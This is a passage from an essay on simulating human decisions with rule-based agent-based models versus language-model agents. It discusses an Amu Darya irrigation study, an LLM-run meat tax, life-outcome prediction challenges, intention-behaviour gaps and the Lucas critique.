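An analyst can trace a cause in an ABM by following the rules back from the outcome. A language-model agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the analyst has to change one fact at a time and see whether the agent's choice changes. This can show which facts affect the choice, but not why the model gives them the weight it does. Large ABMs can also be hard to understand. CovidSim's auditors needed thousands of runs to find the parameters that mattered most, and they could do this only because every parameter had a name and a value they could change.

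An ABM's rules also stay the same until somebody edits them, whereas switching to a new language model can change how every agent behaves. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 2 agents were very forgiving in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while Llama 3 agents were more exploitative. In another, simulated survey results from April 2023 differed from those from July. A modeller who switches to a new model therefore has to validate the agents again.

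### Four versions of the same river

Modellers can combine methods. In *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in a simulation of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine farming households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Water used upstream doesn't reach the households downstream or the lake at the end of the river, where the households also fish. Water, crops and fish follow the same equations in every design, and each simulation covers 100 years.

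In the ordinary ABM, farmers follow a rule based on their last harvest, their savings and the water they expect. In the generative version, a language model receives similar information and picks the number of fields. In a third version, a language model turns a written description of the basin into simple games between farmers and plays them.

In the fourth version, an expert rewrites those games with explicit payoffs, and a mathematical solver chooses the farmers' actions. It finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither farmer would gain by changing alone. Each farmer's payoff from the irrigation game is

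income − costs − τ × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields

where τ sets a tax on the harm that irrigation does to others. If τ is 0.25 and two neighbours each plan eight fields, each pays 32. A farmer who cuts back to four pays only 12.

The table shows household wealth after 100 years and how often households combined farming with fishing. The language-model rows are for the generative version with DeepSeek-R1.

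| How farmers choose | Poorest household | Richest household | Farming and fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a selfish persona | −7,133 | 2,850 | 0% |
| Language model with an altruistic persona | −1,204 | 1,638 | 6% |
| Solver, no tax | −246 | 3,310 | 6% |
| Solver, τ = 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |

Only the version with the tax sustained both farming and fishing. In the ordinary ABM, upstream households farmed while those downstream could fish only part of the time. In the third version, the games offered just "high" and "low" irrigation, and the language model never treated "low" as planting nothing. Poor households kept paying to irrigate and went deep into debt.

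Shi and colleagues conclude that explicit payoffs shaped behaviour better than prompts did. The poorest household usually ended up better off with altruistic personas than with selfish ones, but in the third version with GPT-OSS-20B, it ended up at −3,122 with altruistic personas and −895 with selfish ones.

However, the comparison between payoffs and prompts wasn't fair, because the solver responds to the tax by design, while the language-model farmers never faced a tax. A better test would describe the same tax in their prompts. Shi and colleagues also didn't compare any version with the choices of real farmers, and a prosperous simulation isn't necessarily realistic. Irrigation has largely dried up the Aral Sea, which the Amu Darya once fed. The comparison is better evidence that the choice of method matters, since the same river can support everyone or leave most households in debt depending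 on how the simulated farmers make decisions.

### Giving the language model fewer decisions

A simulation can also use rules for most agents and a language model for a few important ones. Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models*, did this in a land-use model. Rule-based agents represented farmers and other land users, and a language model, gpt-4-1106-preview, played only the government institution that taxes meat. Its goal was to keep meat production at its starting level while demand rose for 70 years. At each policy review, it received a record of its past tax changes and how far production had missed the target, then chose a tax change between −5 and +5.

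Without a tax, production exceeded the target by about 140% in year 70. With the basic language-model institution, the excess peaked at 100 to 120% and then fell towards zero once demand stopped rising. An optimising program did much better, but only with abrupt tax changes that a real government would be unlikely to make. The optimiser could also try many sequences of taxes on the simulation, while the language model had to act without information about what would happen next.

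Small changes to the design had large effects. When the prompt asked for the tax change before the reasoning, the institution became inconsistent and missed the target even after demand had levelled off. One reply first suggested a moderate tax cut and then proposed an increase. A version that could learn from experience made smaller, steadier changes and reached the target. In another version, the model played an economist, an environmentalist, a meat producer, a policy analyst and a government official who debated the tax. The official rarely made large changes, and this version did worse than the basic one.

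Zeng and colleagues note that the basic institution's cautious steps resemble how real governments make policy. This is a judgement of believability, since they didn't compare the institution's decisions with a government's record. But the design avoids some of the problems that *Too human to model* describes. Governments make tax decisions over months or years and write down their reasons, and an analyst can read every decision a single institution makes. The analyst can also inspect the land users' rules.

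*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Language models decide on investment, regulation and funding, while explicit rules run the market and update the simulation.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

A language model can also help to write the rules and then take no part in the simulation. For the worker with a cough, a modeller could start by prompting it for reasons why someone might go to work or stay home. Suppose the list includes sick pay, local illness, a vulnerable relative and a manager who punishes absences. The modeller would remove anything implausible and turn the rest into a decision rule:

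U = θ₀ + θ₁ × (sick pay) + θ₂ × (local illness) + θ₃ × (vulnerable relative) + θ₄ × (punished last time)

The modeller next estimates the rule's parameters from some real workers' choices and tests the rule on the choices of other workers. The modeller then fixes the rule and runs the simulation without the language model. Each run takes little compute and is repeatable, updates to the language model don't affect the results, and the size of each effect comes from human data.

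This differs from fitting a formula to a language model's own choices, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* did with DeepSeek. Such a formula is also fast and easy to inspect, but it reproduces the language model's mistakes. If DeepSeek's agents are too cautious, the formula will also predict overly cautious choices.

The expert-guided version of the Amu Darya simulation comes close to this design, because a language model drafted the games and an expert rewrote them before the solver ran. But Shi and colleagues didn't estimate the farmers' behaviour from real choices.

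A proposal written as a short formula with named variables is much easier to check than unrestricted code. *ABSClaw* (2026) warns that systems in which language models write simulation code mostly produce unrestricted code, which makes it hard to inspect how agents interact or to compare one simulation with another. The best-fitting rule from Epstein's automated search had three nested square roots. A language model could help avoid such rules by suggesting ingredients that make psychological sense, which the modeller could then test against the data. More ingredients would still make equifinality worse, so the modeller would have to leave out those that don't improve predictions for new people.

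The finished rule can't hold a conversation or produce an option that nobody listed, such as Dana's idea of wearing a mask and working in the stockroom. It also needs data on every factor it includes. The modeller could estimate the effect of sick pay from the 2009 flu survey, but to estimate θ₄ they would have to find out how managers had treated each worker's earlier absences.

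## Which parts of a human decision do both methods miss?

Better rules and better language models could remove many of the errors described so far. Others would remain because they come from people themselves or from gaps in what researchers have recorded about them.

### Lives that the records don't predict

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict what happened to particular families. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave teams of researchers data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. There were 12,942 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had been laid off. They could train their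 models on the real outcomes for half the families. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, which the organisers scored on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with predicting the average, a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%, and a score of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%. A regression with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a better method probably wouldn't have helped much.

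The organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model predicted no better than the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But for the median outcome, this procedure improved on a regression with a single variable by just 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues didn't test language models or other recent methods.

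*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could use government registers covering the whole population. The best of their models identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not. A language model fine-tuned on life histories written out as text did slightly worse than a conventional program.

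The best model using survey data identified 66% of the people who had a child, and it was right in 91% of the cases where it predicted one. It was trained on 987 people with known outcomes, compared with about four million in the registers. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made the task easier, but the survey model still scored no lower than the register model after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. The survey's main advantage was its data on whether people intended to have a child.

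Sivak and colleagues also used a simulation with individual agents to estimate how much of the remaining error was due to chance. Every agent who had a partner and wanted a child tried for one, and conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure occurred at random. On a score that combines the two percentages above, a model given every agent's age, partnership and intentions reached between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. The best model for real people reached 0.76. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for part of the error, and the rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

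These studies predicted events years ahead, and some of those events, such as a layoff, are mostly someone else's decision. Dana's choice tomorrow morning may be easier to predict because the relevant facts are more recent. But a single choice can be more erratic than a pattern over time. Cantrell and colleagues found that scores combining several questions were more predictable than other outcomes. People in the interview study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

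A language model could in principle do better here, because it can use details that questionnaires don't record. It would need recent accounts of people's circumstances and records of what they then did. Even with these, its accuracy may be limited. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the American study and concluded that one should often expect unpredictability even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For choices that really are unpredictable, an ABM can at least give each agent the right probability, as the earlier two-coin rule did for sick workers.

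### What people say they will do

Stated intentions can be very informative. In the Dutch competition, a model using only people's stated intentions to have children did better than most of the survey models. For many other choices, though, people often don't do what they intend.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If both follow bell curves, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the comparison group, but was ahead of only 64% in behaviour.

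Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that barely affected intentions. Behaviour in those experiments still changed by 0.20, so interventions evidently also work in other ways, for example by making people more confident. Later reviews also found that behaviour changed less than intentions. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, and in 25 experiments on activity or diet, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

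A similar gap between intentions and behaviour appeared during COVID-19. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 national surveys from March 2020 to January 2021. Intentions to self-isolate were high, but only 42.5% of people with symptoms reported fully self-isolating, and only 18% reported requesting a test. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may have been lower.

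Suppose 80% of workers in a survey say they would stay home with a cough, but only 50% really would. An ABM calibrated to the survey will keep too many sick agents at home. If its agents always act on their intentions, it will also show a health campaign like those in the 47 experiments changing behaviour about 1.8 times as much as it really does.

A language model has the same problem because it learns from what people write. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that people usually give a straightforward account when asked what they did, but express an intention or a wish when asked what they will do. Asking Dana what she did that day, rather than whether she will go to work, might therefore produce more realistic answers, though this would need testing against real workers.

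*SimBench* (2025) compared language models with people on 20 datasets. The models did best on opinions and self-assessments and worse on choices, such as those between gambles. Human predictions may have the same weakness. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a case study of a digital health programme, a language model predicted how people would behave in described situations about as well as human raters did. Both sets of predictions differed from real behaviour, perhaps because imagining an action is different from carrying it out.

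The gap between intention and action is easier to correct in an ABM. The modeller can add a parameter for the chance that an agent acts on its intention, and let it depend on how difficult the action is. To estimate this parameter, the modeller needs to ask people about their intentions and then observe what the same people do, ideally from attendance records rather than a second questionnaire. The modeller could also use these data to fine-tune a language model.

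### Habits and constraints

Dana may not decide anything in the morning. If she has gone to work with every cough for ten years, she may put on her coat without considering staying home. A rule that compares her pay with the risk of infection would then represent a deliberation that doesn't take place. A daily prompt asking whether she should stay home has the same flaw, since it raises a question she might never have asked herself.

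In Conner and Norman's review, the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.42 across 465 studies. In the 239 that took past behaviour into account, the correlation between intentions and changes in behaviour was 0.22. Some of what looks like people acting on their intentions is therefore people repeating what they did before. Interventions that changed attitudes also had less effect on frequent behaviours, such as diet, than on infrequent ones, such as cancer screening. Habit could explain this, but so could the fact that a screening takes one appointment and a diet takes a choice at every meal.

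Past behaviour isn't always habit, either. Dana may have gone to work with every cough because she could never afford to miss a day. A model that treats her going to work as a preference will get the effect of a policy wrong.

Knowing that 40% of sick workers in a town stay home isn't enough to tell which policy would raise that share. Suppose that in one town everyone can afford to stay home, but only 40% are willing. In another, 80% are willing, but only half of the workers can afford it, among the willing and unwilling alike. Sick pay that makes staying home affordable for everyone would leave the share at 40% in the first town and double it to 80% in the second. A campaign that persuades half of the unwilling would instead raise it to 70% in the first town but only to 45% in the second.

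The British surveys suggest that both refusal and inability were common. Smith and colleagues found lower adherence among key workers, people with a dependent child at home and people in greater financial hardship, all of whom might have found isolation difficult. But adherence was also lower among men and younger people, which is harder to explain by inability. Johns Hopkins' *Adherence to the test, trace and isolate system*, a summary of the first 21 surveys, also linked lower adherence to lower economic status and less knowledge of COVID-19, but not to people's perception of the risk. This casts some doubt on the many epidemic models in which people are careful mainly because they perceive a risk.

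Compensation might help people self-isolate. The BMJ's *Contrasting figures on adherence to self-isolation* (2021) refers to surveys in which people were much more likely to intend to isolate if they were compensated. These surveys also measured intentions, so the effect on behaviour could be smaller. The two American surveys on sick pay gave conflicting results on whether workers with sick pay missed work more often.

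An ABM can represent a known constraint more reliably, because the modeller can remove an option when an agent can't afford it. If a constraint that nobody thought to list comes up in an interview, such as a manager who punishes absences, a language model might take it into account. But the model may misjudge the constraints it is given. In the epidemic simulation by Williams and Hosseinichimeh, agents with enough savings went to work more often, not less.

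Either method would need data on each person's pay, contract and caring duties, linked to what that person did when ill. The best evidence would come from a sick-pay reform that covered some workers before others, so researchers could see who changed their behaviour once they could afford to. Researchers would also need to follow the same people through several illnesses to identify habits.

### Reactions to policies and forecasts

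Even a model that fits past behaviour perfectly can fail when a government introduces a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people's decision rules depend on the policies they expect to face. If the policy changes, the rules will change too, and a model fitted under the old policy will predict behaviour incorrectly. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

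Suppose people in a town usually meet ten others a day, but only five when 2% of the town is infected. A modeller writes this pattern into a rule. The town then introduces regular testing, which keeps half of all infectious people at home. With 2% infected, the rule predicts five contacts a day, each half as risky as before, so a healthy person's risk of infection should halve. But people were using case numbers to judge their own risk. If they are willing to accept the same risk as before, they will go back to meeting ten people a day, and testing won't reduce infections among them. Real people would probably adjust only partly, but the modeller can't use data from before the testing to learn by how much.

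One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected any change in the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically unavailable for five years and then available for one, introducing it would have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicted. He thought the figure would be somewhat lower if firms took longer to adjust.

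Lucas accepted that the models he criticised made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. The same applies to epidemic models that forecast deaths well a few weeks ahead. Predictions about small policy changes may be safer. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an older argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, in which case the old patterns should hold for a while. Extending a familiar restriction by a week might count as modest, but paying people to quarantine for the first time probably wouldn't.

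People can also react to the forecast itself. A forecaster quoted in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) calls this a "self-destructive forecast" and gives the example of the British election of 1970, when Labour was hoping for a landslide and lost. It is hard to tell whether the forecasts affected that result or were wrong. Similarly, if a prediction of many deaths in an epidemic frightens people into staying home, fewer will die, and the prediction will look like a mistake.

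*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes making a separate forecast for each possible reaction, for example one if the government imposes social distancing and one if it doesn't. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. If the public also reads it and becomes more careful without being ordered to, as many Swedes did, the forecasts would have to allow for that too.

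Many epidemic models can't represent such reactions. According to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), a review of 276 studies that modelled COVID-19 interventions found that only 38% tried to include human behaviour, often as a single factor such as compliance. An ABM can do better if its agents have goals and beliefs instead of a fixed response to case numbers. In the testing example, the rule would specify how much risk the agents accept, and the agents would work out how many others to meet. The modeller would still have to estimate that level of risk, and case numbers alone are often not enough to identify such parameters.

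One can put the new policy or the forecast into a language-model agent's prompt, which seems to make it well suited to this problem, but the agent may not respond as people would. *LLM Economist* (2025), which simulates an economy with a tax planner, also has agents vote periodically on who sets the taxes. It presents this as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can change along with the economy. I don't think that is enough, because the critique is about how people respond when the rules change, and changing a simulation's rules doesn't make its agents respond realistically. The evidence from games isn't encouraging either, since only one of twelve models adjusted its cutoff correctly when Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in the ultimatum game.

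Both methods would need data on how people behave when the policy or the forecast changes. Researchers could collect some of it with an epidemic game like the one in Baghdad, which varied the cost of quarantining. They could also show a forecast to a random half of the players and see whether that half stayed home more.
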